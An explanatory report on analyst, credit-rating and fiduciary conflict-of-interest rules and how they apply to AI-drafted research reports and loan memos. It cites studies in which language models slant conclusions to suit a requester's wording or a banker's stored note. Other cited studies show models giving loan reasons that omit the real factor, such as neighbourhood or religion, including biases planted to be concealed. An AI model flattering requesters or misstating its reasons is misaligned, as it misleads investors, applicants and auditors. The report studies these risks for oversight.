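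The banks also had to separate the two departments physically. Senior managers would set the research budget without the bankers, who lost their say over analysts' pay, their evaluations and which companies they covered. Analysts could no longer join sales pitches or roadshows, the tours on which a company and its bankers promote a share sale. For five years, each of the first ten banks had to offer clients research from at least three independent firms. The banks also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets so that investors could compare them with the actual results.

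Bankers and analysts could talk only in specified circumstances, often with a chaperone from the legal or compliance department. In 2010, the court dropped several terms that industry rules already covered. But it refused to let bankers ask analysts about market trends without a chaperone, as Posner reported for the law firm Cooley.

### What an analyst certifies under Regulation AC

The settlement bound only the banks that signed it. The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), known as Regulation AC, applies to research from brokers generally, on bonds as well as shares.

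Rule 501 requires each written report to carry two statements by the analyst. In the first, the analyst certifies that all the views in the report accurately reflect their personal views about the securities and companies it covers. In the second, they certify that no part of their pay was, is or will be directly or indirectly related to the specific recommendations. If any of their pay is so related, they must instead disclose its source, amount and purpose and warn that it could have influenced the report.

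Rule 502 covers interviews, seminars and other public appearances. For every quarter in which an analyst makes a public appearance, the broker must record similar statements from the analyst. If the analyst doesn't provide them, the broker must notify its regulator and disclose this in the analyst's reports for 120 days.

Only a "natural person" can be a research analyst under the regulation, so an AI model can't sign the certification. The duty to certify falls on whoever is primarily responsible for the report's content, and a firm can't avoid it by leaving names off the report. Junior analysts don't have to certify. The regulation generally doesn't cover internal documents that clients never receive or analyses written for fewer than fifteen people. These exclusions apply to most credit memos and any advice written for a single client.

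The SEC also explained that supervisors can ask for revisions to a report, and that the analyst may sign the certificate if they still believe the final version. If the analyst no longer believes it, the firm can't publish it. The certificate covers the analysis as well as the rating, so adding a "buy" rating to a negative analysis could make the certificate false.

This is a light requirement. SEC staff estimated that adding the statements would take one minute per report, and investors can't sue a firm merely for omitting them. Whether they can sue over an insincere opinion depends on other laws. Enforcement seems to have been rare. When the SEC brought a case against the former Deutsche Bank analyst Grom, Compliance Week remarked that the regulation had been "extremely quiet" for 13 years. That may be because few analysts signed reports they disbelieved, or because few put their doubts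 in an e-mail.

### What FINRA Rule 2241 forbids

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the brokers' self-regulatory body, and the SEC approves its rules. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, adopted in 2015, deals with research on shares and concentrates on who can influence the analyst. Firms must write and enforce policies that meet these requirements, all from paragraph (b)(2):

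| Subject | Clause | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | C, E | Keep bankers out of decisions on analysts' pay, and ban pay based on banking deals or contributions to banking |
| Pay | F | Have a committee without bankers approve each lead analyst's pay every year and record the reasons |
| Review before publication | A | Ban bankers from reviewing or approving reports, and restrict or ban review by others outside research, except legal and compliance staff |
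| Review before publication | N | Let the company under analysis check facts only |
| Pressure | G | Insulate analysts from review, pressure or oversight by bankers and others who might be biased, including sales and trading staff |
| Pressure | H | Ban retaliation for an unfavourable report |
| Promises | K | Ban promises of favourable research in return for business |

The pay committee has to consider the quality of the analyst's work and how the recommended shares performed. It also considers how clients and the sales force rate the analyst, so an analyst still has some reason to keep both happy.

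Analysts can send parts of a draft to the company, or to colleagues outside banking, to check the facts. Those parts can't include the summary, the rating or the price target, and legal or compliance staff must receive the complete draft first. If the research department later wants to change the rating, it must justify the change in writing and get written permission. The firm keeps the drafts and the final report for three years.

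Paragraph (c) requires each rating or price target in a research report to have a reasonable basis, a clear explanation of any valuation method and a fair presentation of the risks. Firms must disclose what percentage of the stocks they rate are buys, holds and sells, so readers can see if a firm almost never recommends selling. They must also disclose how many companies in each group were recent banking clients.

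Firms with little investment banking business are exempt from several clauses, including the ban on bankers reviewing research, but they must still insulate their analysts from pressure.

### Whether recommendations changed

The reforms partly worked. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms took effect, analysts whose firms had ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to issue an unfavourable recommendation. An earlier version, by Wang and Kadan with their co-authors, reported the same reluctance towards companies that had sold shares to the public, especially among analysts whose firms had managed the sale.

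Many brokers also replaced their five-grade scales with three grades. Favourable recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common and less informative. Researchers usually judge how informative a recommendation is by how much the share price moves when it is published. If a broker recommends buying 70 of the 100 companies it covers, another "buy" gives investors little information. If it cuts the number to 40, investors may take each one more seriously, but the other 60 now include companies the analyst simply finds unremarkable. Overall, recommendations became less informative, so investors may have received advice that was less biased but also less useful.

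These changes coincided with the aftermath of the dot-com crash, when analysts had good reason to be gloomier. New industry rules, Regulation AC and the settlement also arrived within about eighteen months, so it is hard to tell which of them had an effect. *Analysts' Advice on IPOs and Regulations* (Boissin, Madureira and Singh, 2023) found the bias these reforms addressed in both the United States and the European Union, where analysts at firms managing a company's first public share sale had been more optimistic about it before regulation.

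Some researchers doubt that the bias did much damage. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, agreed that banking conflicts had made analysts more optimistic, especially during the bubble. But share prices and trading volumes reacted in ways that suggested investors had allowed for the optimism. Returns over the year after an analyst changed a recommendation were also unrelated to the size of the conflict.

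That resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people may discount a chatbot's flattery. But prices mostly reflect the decisions of large investors, and the junior analyst at Merrill Lynch was worried about retired couples. Investors who wanted to discount a recommendation could also find out which bank had sold the company's shares, whereas no public record would show what an analyst had asked a model to conclude.

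### The end of the settlement's restrictions

In June and December 2025, the remaining banks asked the court to end the restrictions they had accepted in the settlement, known as undertakings. The SEC consented on 5 December (SEC, 2025). The original judgments had anticipated that new rules would replace the undertakings, and the SEC considered that Rule 2241 now addressed the same concerns. Its notice to the court consented "without adopting or joining" the banks' motions (SEC, 2025), so the SEC accepted the outcome without endorsing every argument for it.

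The most important difference between the settlement and Rule 2241 is how they treat contact between bankers and analysts. The settlement banned direct contact, with narrow exceptions, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The banks said a banker couldn't even ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call. Rule 2241 lets a firm allow harmless contact if it manages the conflicts of interest.

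FINRA's president, Cook, defended the change in *Time to Move On*, an article published after the SEC's decision. He argues that the settlement covered only a few firms, while Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 others. He adds that FINRA's rules go further in some respects, for example by banning the selective release of research to favoured clients. He also cites a 2022 SEC staff study, which found that fewer analysts were covering smaller companies, as a reason to reconsider rules that affect research.

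Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had criticised the decision in the *Wall Street Journal* on 21 December, focusing on the loss of the chaperones. He cited an analyst at a bank outside the settlement who had improperly helped seek business from a company planning to go public in 2014. Cook replied that FINRA had punished this conduct, along with similar conduct on the same deal at several banks inside the settlement.

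The 2014 case weakens Levitt's argument, because the chaperones hadn't kept the other banks' analysts out of the contest, but FINRA's own rules hadn't either. Cook also points out that regulators never brought a research case under the settlement. That could mean its terms were redundant, or that the banks obeyed them. Cook leads the organisation whose rule replaced the settlement, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether that rule is good enough. He writes that the court has approved the changes, which leaves Rule 2241 as the main barrier between bankers and analysts.

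### Who may write the prompt

Neither Regulation AC nor Rule 2241 mentions prompts. A bank might use a language model to draft a research report on a software company that its bankers hope to advise on a share sale.

A banker should not write the prompt for an AI-drafted research report. Rule 2241 bars bankers from reviewing a finished draft, and telling the model what to conclude gives a banker more influence than reading the result would. The clause on review doesn't literally cover instructions given before a draft exists. But firms must also insulate analysts from bankers' pressure and promote research that reflects analysts' "truly held opinions", and a banker's prompt seems incompatible with both duties.

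A junior analyst may write the prompt that sets a report's conclusion. FINRA counts anyone who reports to the lead analyst and helps prepare the substance of a report as a research analyst, so its protections against pressure cover junior analysts too. But Regulation AC requires only the lead analyst to sign a certification, and the lead analyst may never have seen the prompt. A firm could easily fix this by attaching the full prompt to the draft.

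Rule 2241 is harder to apply to standing instructions, such as a system prompt used for every report. A technology team outside the research department may write that prompt, and its managers may want the tool to please clients. Powdthavee found that an instruction to maximise user satisfaction weakened warnings about fraudulent investments. Under the rule, a person has the "ability to influence" a report if they must review it or have exercised authority to review or change it. An engineer who wrote "be constructive about companies" six months ago doesn't clearly meet that definition, though the words could affect everything the firm publishes. The research department should therefore approve the standing instructions itself.

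The analyst may also want a particular answer, perhaps because they recommended the share last year or depend on the company's managers for meetings. Rule 2241 doesn't expressly stop them from typing "show that this company is undervalued", the kind of request that moved the estimates in the hospital test. The rule's pay clauses can't help much here. They reduce an analyst's motive to please the bankers, but a model isn't paid, and one sentence in the request can still slant its analysis.

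### A banker's note in shared context

Now suppose the analyst's request is neutral, but the assistant can search the firm's client files. In one file, a banker has written that the software company will soon choose a bank and is "sensitive about its valuation".

A note can slant the draft without the analyst knowing that the note exists. Stored notes changed models' answers in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, and a passing hint did so in the earnings call test. Rule 2241 should therefore be read broadly enough to treat the note as improper influence, even though the banker hasn't reviewed a draft, approached the analyst or threatened anyone, and the analyst feels no pressure.

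Firms must have barriers "reasonably designed" to insulate analysts from bankers. A bank that lets its research assistant read bankers' notes would struggle to argue that its barriers meet this standard, though FINRA could interpret the rule differently. The settlement's ban on direct contact might have made the answer clearer, at least when a banker wrote the note for the analyst. Now that the ban has been removed, each firm has more of the decision to make itself.

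The contents of the note also matter. A banker who adds "the company lost its largest customer in March" to a client file has supplied a relevant fact, unlike one who records what the company hopes to read. But if the banker learned the fact in confidential talks, publishing it would create a different legal problem. If the banker added it after seeing the draft, the firm has broken the ban on bankers reviewing drafts, because the exception for fact-checking doesn't cover them.

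A shared assistant with a common memory could also reveal analysts' views to bankers. At Merrill Lynch, bankers learned about planned ratings from e-mails. With such an assistant, a banker might only have to ask what the analysts think of a company. Separate files and chat histories for research would address both problems, and a log of every document the model retrieved would let compliance staff check that the separation works.

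### Certifying a conclusion the model produced

An analyst can honestly certify a conclusion that a model drafted. The SEC lets analysts certify a report that supervisors have revised, provided the analysts believe the final version, and the same test can apply to a model's draft. If the analyst has read the evidence, examined the assumptions and come to agree with the conclusion, the view is the analyst's own.

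The signature's value is less clear when the analyst had no view before reading the draft. Blodget had written down a contrary opinion, so a certificate on the GoTo report would have been false. An analyst who asks for a case to buy, finds it convincing and signs is sincere, even if a case to sell would have convinced them equally well. Regulation AC requires analysts to certify that they believe what the report says, and a persuasive draft can produce that belief.

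The "reasonable basis" requirement in Rule 2241 helps prevent careless work, because the analyst has to explain the valuation method and the risks. It does less to constrain which rating the analyst chooses, since an analyst could probably give a reasonable basis for either the "buy" or the "sell" in the earlier valuation example.

Saved prompts would provide better evidence. Suppose the analyst's first, neutral request produced a "hold", and a second request for reasons to buy produced the published "buy". A supervisor could ask why the analyst preferred the second answer, and new evidence would be easier to accept as a reason than a repeated request. The prompts wouldn't prove that the analyst secretly agreed with the "hold", because a model's output isn't the analyst's opinion.

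When a report comes from a firm's quantitative or technical model and no individual analyst is identified, the SEC lets the firm certify, in place of an analyst, that the report accurately reflects the model. This works for a formula that always gives the same rating for the same data. A language model fits the exception poorly because its conclusion can reverse when the instructions change, as Claude Code's usually did in the immigration study, and either conclusion would accurately reflect the model.

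The SEC's limit on this exception is a better precedent. If an analyst's pay depends on how a quantitative model performs, the SEC considers the report to contain the analyst's subjective views, expressed through the model's design, and requires the analyst to certify it. A prompt can shape an opinion at least as much as a formula's design can. By that reasoning, a firm shouldn't treat an AI-drafted report as the neutral product of its software, and the analyst responsible for the request should certify it.

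### Rules that name AI

FINRA has mostly applied its existing rules to AI. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, it reminded firms that those rules, including the duty to supervise, are technology-neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. An American analyst therefore has the same obligations whether a model or a junior colleague wrote the first draft.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, amended its regulations for research analysts in December 2024 to state explicitly that analysts who use AI tools are solely responsible for research based on the output, however little they use the tools. Guidelines from January 2025 also require analysts to tell clients the extent of their AI use. A client who learns that a model helped with a report knows to be careful, but still doesn't know whether the analyst asked the model a neutral question.

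China's brokers received more specific instructions in October 2026. The Securities Association of China, their industry body, had found that firms generally set no limits on the use of AI in research, and that individual analysts had repeated false AI-generated content in public. *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容*, in the newspaper *Securities Times*, reports that the association told analysts not to directly adopt unverified AI-generated data, views, market projections or research conclusions. The association also advised firms to check that AI output is true, logical and compliant. These statements come from a statistical report on the industry in 2025, so they may carry less force than a formal rule.

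The association's stated concern is hallucination, meaning false content that a model presents as fact. Whether the ban also covers slanted opinions depends on what verifying a conclusion requires. *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* (李, 2026), a commentary in the same newspaper, argues that analysts should trace each figure to its source, test the logic and reassess the key assumptions behind a profit forecast. An analyst who did all this would at least have to consider why the model chose one growth rate over another. The commentary also notes that China's practice rules already require a dedicated analyst to review each report's quality before publication, but contain no special provision for AI.

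The association has also drafted a separate code for sponsor representatives, the professionals who vouch for companies seeking to list their shares. It would forbid them to substitute AI output for their professional judgment.

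## Credit ratings and loan memos: shopping for a favourable opinion

Wall Street's research rules are meant to stop an analyst's colleagues from influencing a report. With credit ratings, the pressure comes from the customer, who can take the work elsewhere. A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower or bond is to default, and AAA is the highest grade. The company or bank selling a bond has paid for its rating since the 1970s, as Skreta and Veldkamp note. Under this issuer-pays model, investors rely on ratings they didn't commission.

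*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that a bank pays only if the agency delivers the rating it wants. Otherwise, the bank can "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". This practice, called ratings shopping, can mislead investors even if every agency is honest.

### Why the best of three honest ratings is too high

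Suppose a bond's true quality is 60 out of 100, and each of three agencies is equally likely to score it 50, 60 or 70, independently of the others. Each agency is right on average. Their scores can combine in 27 equally likely ways. The best score is 70 in 19 of these, 60 in seven and 50 in only one. If the issuer publishes only the best score, investors will on average see:

(19 × 70 + 7 × 60 + 1 × 50) / 27 = 66.7

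The extra 6.7 points come entirely from the selection. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of agencies and for a simpler bond, which each agency is equally likely to score 59, 60 or 61.

| Scores the issuer can choose from | Average best score, complex bond | Average best score, simple bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 60.9 |
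| 10 | 69.8 | 61.0 |

Skreta and Veldkamp use this difference between simple and complex assets to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only decades after issuers began paying for them. When assets are simple, agencies mostly agree, so the issuer gains little by shopping. As assets become more complex, ratings differ more and the most favourable one is further from the truth. More competition among agencies makes this worse because it gives the issuer more ratings to choose from.

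Investors could subtract the 6.7 points if they knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies, but they see only the rating it published. The middle of the three scores is exactly right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for a single score, so collecting several opinions helps readers if the issuer can't choose which one to publish. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could also cause the market for information to collapse.

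### Ratings that departed from the agency's own model

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were among the most complex assets that agencies rated before the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO is a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities whose income goes to investors in slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranches first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the pool as a whole. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, using data from one of the three largest agencies, which they did not name.

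The agency's model determined how much of each CDO could be AAA. It simulated losses on the pool and found a level that losses should almost never exceed. Fitch, for example, allowed a 0.08% probability of exceeding it over seven years. If that loss level was 30% of the pool, the lower tranches had to be large enough to absorb 30%, and the remaining 70% could be AAA. Griffin and Tang's 2009 version of the study compares the model's results with the ratings the agency actually gave.

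| CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 | AAA share allowed by the model | AAA share the agency approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 points |
| Fifth with the lowest model results | 42.6% | 69.4% | 26.8 points |
| Fifth with the highest model results | about 85% | 85.3% | about 0 |

The weakest deals received the largest adjustments, so CDOs with very different pools ended up with AAA tranches of similar size. The average adjustment reached 18.2 points in 2007, the last year of the boom.

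Agencies had always made clear that a rating was a committee's judgment and not just a model's output. A committee might reasonably give credit for an experienced manager, insurance, extra collateral or a reserve line of credit. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained very little of the adjustments. More importantly, the AAA tranches of CDOs with large adjustments were more likely to be downgraded by July 2009, even compared with CDOs of the same type and year. If the committees had spotted real strengths that the model missed, those CDOs should have done better than others. An unmeasured factor could still explain some of the adjustments, but only if it made the committees more generous and also made the deals worse.

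The agency also failed to apply its published standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. New deals then began to meet the AAA standard, but follow-up reports on the older ones kept using the looser one. Given both problems, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for BBB, the lowest investment-grade letter rating. In the 2009 version, they put the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

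### Shopping and catering

The issuers could shop around, though none of this proves that they did. The agencies gave them free copies of the rating software, and they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. They could also argue with the agency over its assumptions. If they still disagreed, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

If shopping were the only problem, tranches rated AAA by two agencies should have been safer than those with a single AAA, because the issuer had not needed to hide a worse opinion. The evidence is mixed. Griffin and Tang cite Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found fewer downgrades among CDOs of asset-backed securities with several ratings, but the difference disappeared in Griffin and Tang's own sample when they controlled for the year of issue. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013)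 found that AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one, and that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a rival was more lenient. They call this catering, meaning that the agency changes its opinion to keep the customer.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of the same agency, one that rated new deals and one that monitored them afterwards. The departments had different financial incentives, and the one rating new deals made more favourable assumptions. Neither changes to the collateral pool nor the time between the two departments' reports explained the difference. The deals that received the more generous assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

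Catering is a closer parallel to sycophancy in a language model than shopping is, because the agency shifts its opinion towards what the customer wants. Shopping only requires that opinions vary, so that the customer can choose a favourable one.

### What US rules require of rating agencies

The SEC allows the issuer-pays model. Its Rule 17g-5, as it stands in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), treats payment by the issuer as a conflict of interest that an agency may have if it discloses the conflict and enforces written policies to manage it. The rule prohibits some other conflicts outright. An agency can't issue a rating at the request of a customer that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year, and its analysts can't own securities of a company they rate.

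For CDOs and other asset-backed securities, the rule also requires whoever arranges the deal to post everything it gives the hired agency for the rating on a password-protected website at the same time. The hired agency must list each deal it has started to rate on its own site. Other registered agencies can use both sites for free, so a rival can publish its own rating without being hired by the issuer. To keep its access, an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them. The law firm Chapman and Cutler traces these requirements to a 2009 amendment prompted by concerns about ratings shopping.

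These provisions leave some evidence of shopping, because a rival agency could notice that another had listed a deal and never rated it. But investors don't have access to the sites, and the rule doesn't require the arranger to post the preliminary ratings it rejected.

Later rules deal with ratings that a conflict has already affected. Brotman (2014) explains that Congress wanted to close the revolving door between rating agencies and the companies they rate, so an agency must review an employee's past work when that employee takes a job with a company whose securities they rated. If the review finds that a conflict influenced a rating, Rule 17g-8 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Policies, procedures, and internal controls*, 2020) requires the agency to promptly decide whether to change the rating so that it is "solely a product" of its documented methods, then publish a revised rating or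 confirm the old one. If it has done neither within 15 days of the discovery, it must place the rating on watch and explain why.

The same rule requires agencies to apply material changes in method consistently to current and future ratings. That seems to rule out the situation Griffin and Tang found, in which old and new CDOs had AAA ratings based on different standards after April 2007.

### Private ratings in insurers' portfolios

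Ratings shopping now worries regulators mainly in private credit, loans that investment firms arrange outside the banks and public bond markets. American life insurers have bought a great deal of it. Nearly half of their bonds are privately placed (Rosanes, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*, 2026), and their holdings of private, illiquid bonds reached $807 billion in 2025 (Rosanes, *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*, 2026).

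Many of these investments have private letter ratings, which the agency shares only with the parties involved. The World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* column by Gillian Tett, reports that insurers' use of private ratings has grown tenfold since 2018. It also reports a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that ratings on loans held by American insurers may have been systematically inflated. Insurers linked to private equity groups relied on private letter ratings for a quarter of their investments in 2024.

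An insurer that holds a highly rated loan can set aside less capital against losses, so it may prefer a generous rating, as the borrower does. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, by contrast, the buyer wants an accurate rating and the issuer conceals unfavourable ones. Making investors commission the ratings would not help if they want the same rating as the borrower. The policyholders, who depend on the insurer's solvency, have no part in the choice of rating.

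The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, has begun to respond with new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, as Rodriguez (2026) reports in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*. The regulators also had to defend their record that month after Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Wall Street's influence over insurers, as Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) describes.

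### Rerunning a prompt

A bank employee who drafts an opinion with a language model can shop for a conclusion much more easily than a CDO issuer could. The employee can ask again, perhaps with different wording or a different model, and keep the draft that suits them, without having to break a contract or persuade another agency to take the work.

This can work even if every request is neutral. When Claude Code analysed the immigration data under neutral instructions, 2 of its 20 runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis. If the true chance is one in ten, the chance of getting at least one favourable report from *n* runs is:

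1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each run independently has a 10% chance of producing a favourable opinion, the chance of getting at least one is 41% for five runs, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. At five minutes a draft, ten attempts take less than an hour. A paired-prompt test would not catch this kind of shopping, because the bias comes from the requester's choice of which draft to keep. The final draft came from a neutral request, and the model may be no more favourable on average than it should be.

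Runs of one model are probably less independent than the ratings of three agencies, since they share the same training and blind spots. If every run treats a borrower's debts the same way, the requester has less variety to choose from, as in the simple-bond column of the table. Changing the wording or switching models increases the variety. A requester can also shop without meaning to. An analyst who rejects four drafts because they "miss the point" and accepts the fifth may sincerely believe the fifth is better written.

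The rating agencies' rules have no counterpart for AI-drafted loan memos. Under Rule 17g-5, a rival agency can at least examine the same file and reach its own view. A credit committee sees one memo, and unless the bank keeps discarded drafts, nobody but the requester can find out how many came before it. The look-back standard would be easier to apply to loan memos. A bank could check whether its approved prompt, run several times on the same file, usually produces the memo's conclusion.

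### Reasons for refusing a mortgage

A committee that can't see the discarded drafts might examine the reasons in the memo instead. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what influenced its decision. Both varied details about the applicant or the neighbourhood but not the requested conclusion, so they don't measure how much a loan officer could change a memo's conclusion by asking for an approval.

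*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused in 2023. Each model received every application twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to an ethnic minority, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts, loan and property value stayed the same. Only the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income changed, and the researchers matched neighbourhoods to keep the income figures close. The models had to approve or deny the loan and, if they denied it, choose from nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government.

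Across 8,373 pairs, three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by an average of 12.0, 8.8 and 4.1 percentage points. The table shows results for mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where some of the largest gaps occurred. The figures for reasons cover only pairs in which the model denied both versions.

| Model | Outcome | Minority neighbourhood | White neighbourhood |
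|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Denied | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Denial cited collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Denied | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Denial cited insufficient cash | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Denial cited "other" | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The loan-to-value ratio was identical in both versions, so the collateral was no worse. The prompt contained nothing about savings or credit history, yet the finance-trained Llama model cited a lack of cash about twice as often for the minority neighbourhood and, in several states, also cited credit history more often. Mistral's approval decisions differed little between neighbourhoods, with an average gap of 0.6 points. An audit of approvals alone would have passed Mistral, even though it gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods more reasons for refusal, and vaguer ones.

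Instructions to be fair had mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the model began citing credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods. Telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1 points. Agarwal and colleagues tested 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. A general instruction to avoid discrimination raised the number in which "other" was significantly more common for the minority neighbourhood from 20 to 35.

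The models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the systems a large bank would probably use. They also had no credit scores, which may have led them to rely more on the neighbourhood. And the researchers did not use the chat format each model was trained on, which could have weakened the fairness instructions in particular. The gaps may therefore differ in size in a bank's own system. The method does carry over, because comparing the reasons given for two versions of one application can expose a problem that is not visible in either version alone.

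### What the reasoning leaves out

Larger models can also give reasons that omit what changed their decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They had another language model read a few applications, propose traits that might matter, and then rewrite each application to strengthen or remove one trait. The researchers counted a trait as an unmentioned bias if it significantly changed approvals and the tested models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

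Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed by a single sentence about religion, the model rejected one and approved the other. In the rejection, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as too serious a concern to overcome. In the approval, it argued that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have looked like ordinary credit analysis to a reader.

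Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, favoured formally written applications by 4.4 points. The effect is small, but a loan officer can change the wording without changing any figures.

The two studies found biases in opposite directions. The small models in the mortgage audit were harsher on minority neighbourhoods, while every racial, ethnic or religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues detected in the loan task favoured the minority applicant. The models, data and cues all differed, so a bank cannot infer much from either result about the direction of bias in its own system. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that an unmentioned factor may be legitimate, and that their rewritten applications sometimes changed more than the intended trait.

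To check their method, they used Gemma 3 27B's system prompt to give it a known bias, sometimes telling it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. Their tests detected 85% of these secret biases and identified the direction correctly each time. So a person who writes the system prompt can slant decisions and conceal the slant, but comparing paired applications will often reveal it. However, these biases concerned particular traits. An instruction to favour every borrower would affect both versions of an application equally, so the comparison would not reveal it.

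### The duty to tell applicants why

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons specifically. The lender can't simply cite its internal standards or policies. Agarwal and colleagues think that giving "other" as a reason, without explanation, comes close to failing this requirement.

A false specific reason can be worse than a vague one. An applicant who is told that the problem was "insufficient cash" may spend a year saving, even though the model had no information about their savings and the neighbourhood was the deciding factor. The reason looks compliant, and the applicant can't tell that a different address would have changed the decision. A lender that copies a model's reasons into its letter therefore can't be confident that they are the principal ones.

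Regulation B dates from a time when lenders wrote these notices themselves. Agarwal and colleagues say it leaves several questions open, including whether each reason must be traceable to something in the application, and who is accountable when the reasoning comes from another company's model. The two government-sponsored mortgage companies also require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Freddie Mac issued its AI governance framework in December 2025, and Fannie Mae followed in April 2026. According to Agarwal and colleagues, both frameworks focus mainly on monitoring outcomes, which is the kind of check that Mistral would have passed.

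Regulation B requires a lender to explain its decision only when it turns someone down. If a loan officer keeps asking the model until it recommends approval, the borrower gets the money and has no reason to complain. The bank's shareholders and depositors bear the risk of a bad loan, but the regulation does not entitle them to an explanation.

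## Fiduciary duty: when an adviser or a board relies on a drafted opinion

Shareholders have no rights under Regulation B, but they, the clients of investment advisers and the members of pension plans all have rights under fiduciary law. The duties of care and loyalty mostly concern how someone reached a decision, not whether it turned out well, so in principle they should cover an opinion whose conclusion came from the wording of a request. In practice, a lot depends on whether anyone can prove what the request was.

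### Capital Gains and sincere but biased advice

In 1960, Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November, it bought shares shortly before recommending them for long-term investment, waited a few days for the price to rise, and sold at a profit. It didn't tell its subscribers, and the SEC asked a court to make the firm disclose such trades in future.

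Two lower courts refused the SEC an injunction against Capital Gains Research Bureau because the SEC hadn't shown that the firm intended to harm its clients or that any client had lost money. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). It held that the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which bans any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client, doesn't require the SEC to prove intent or loss. The SEC could get its injunction even if the firm honestly believed its advice was sound.

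The justices relied on the SEC study that led to the Act. In that study, advisers had worried about bias they might not notice. One leading adviser said he would emphasize subconscious motives. Under a professional code quoted in the study, advisers were to stay free of "the subtle influence of prejudice, conscious or unconscious".

This reasoning applies well to an adviser who asks a model to argue for buying a security and then finds the argument convincing. The adviser could honestly sign a certificate like the one Regulation AC requires of analysts. But under *Capital Gains*, sincerity is no defence if the adviser had an undisclosed financial interest in the answer.

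But that case concerned trades, which leave records. An adviser with no money at stake might also tell an AI to "show that this company is undervalued." The justices probably didn't have that kind of conflict in mind, so a complaint about it would have to rest on the duty of care.

### What an adviser owes a client

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) explains an adviser's duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty requires an adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, given the client's objectives. Both duties apply throughout the relationship. Some commenters asked for detailed rules, but the SEC preferred broad principles that advisers could apply to their own services.

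An adviser also needs a reasonable basis for each recommendation. Interactive Brokers' training paper *Spotlight Investment Advisers Act of 1940 Fiduciary Duty* describes this as a duty to investigate enough to avoid relying on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information".

If a model's memo leaves out that the company lost its largest customer in March, an adviser who passes it on without checking the company's filings has probably breached the duty to make a reasonable investigation. If the memo includes every fact but values the company with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, a breach is harder to identify, because a competent adviser could defend both figures. A reasonable investigation would at least include asking how the valuation changes at 9% and 2%, but few clients could prove that their adviser never asked.

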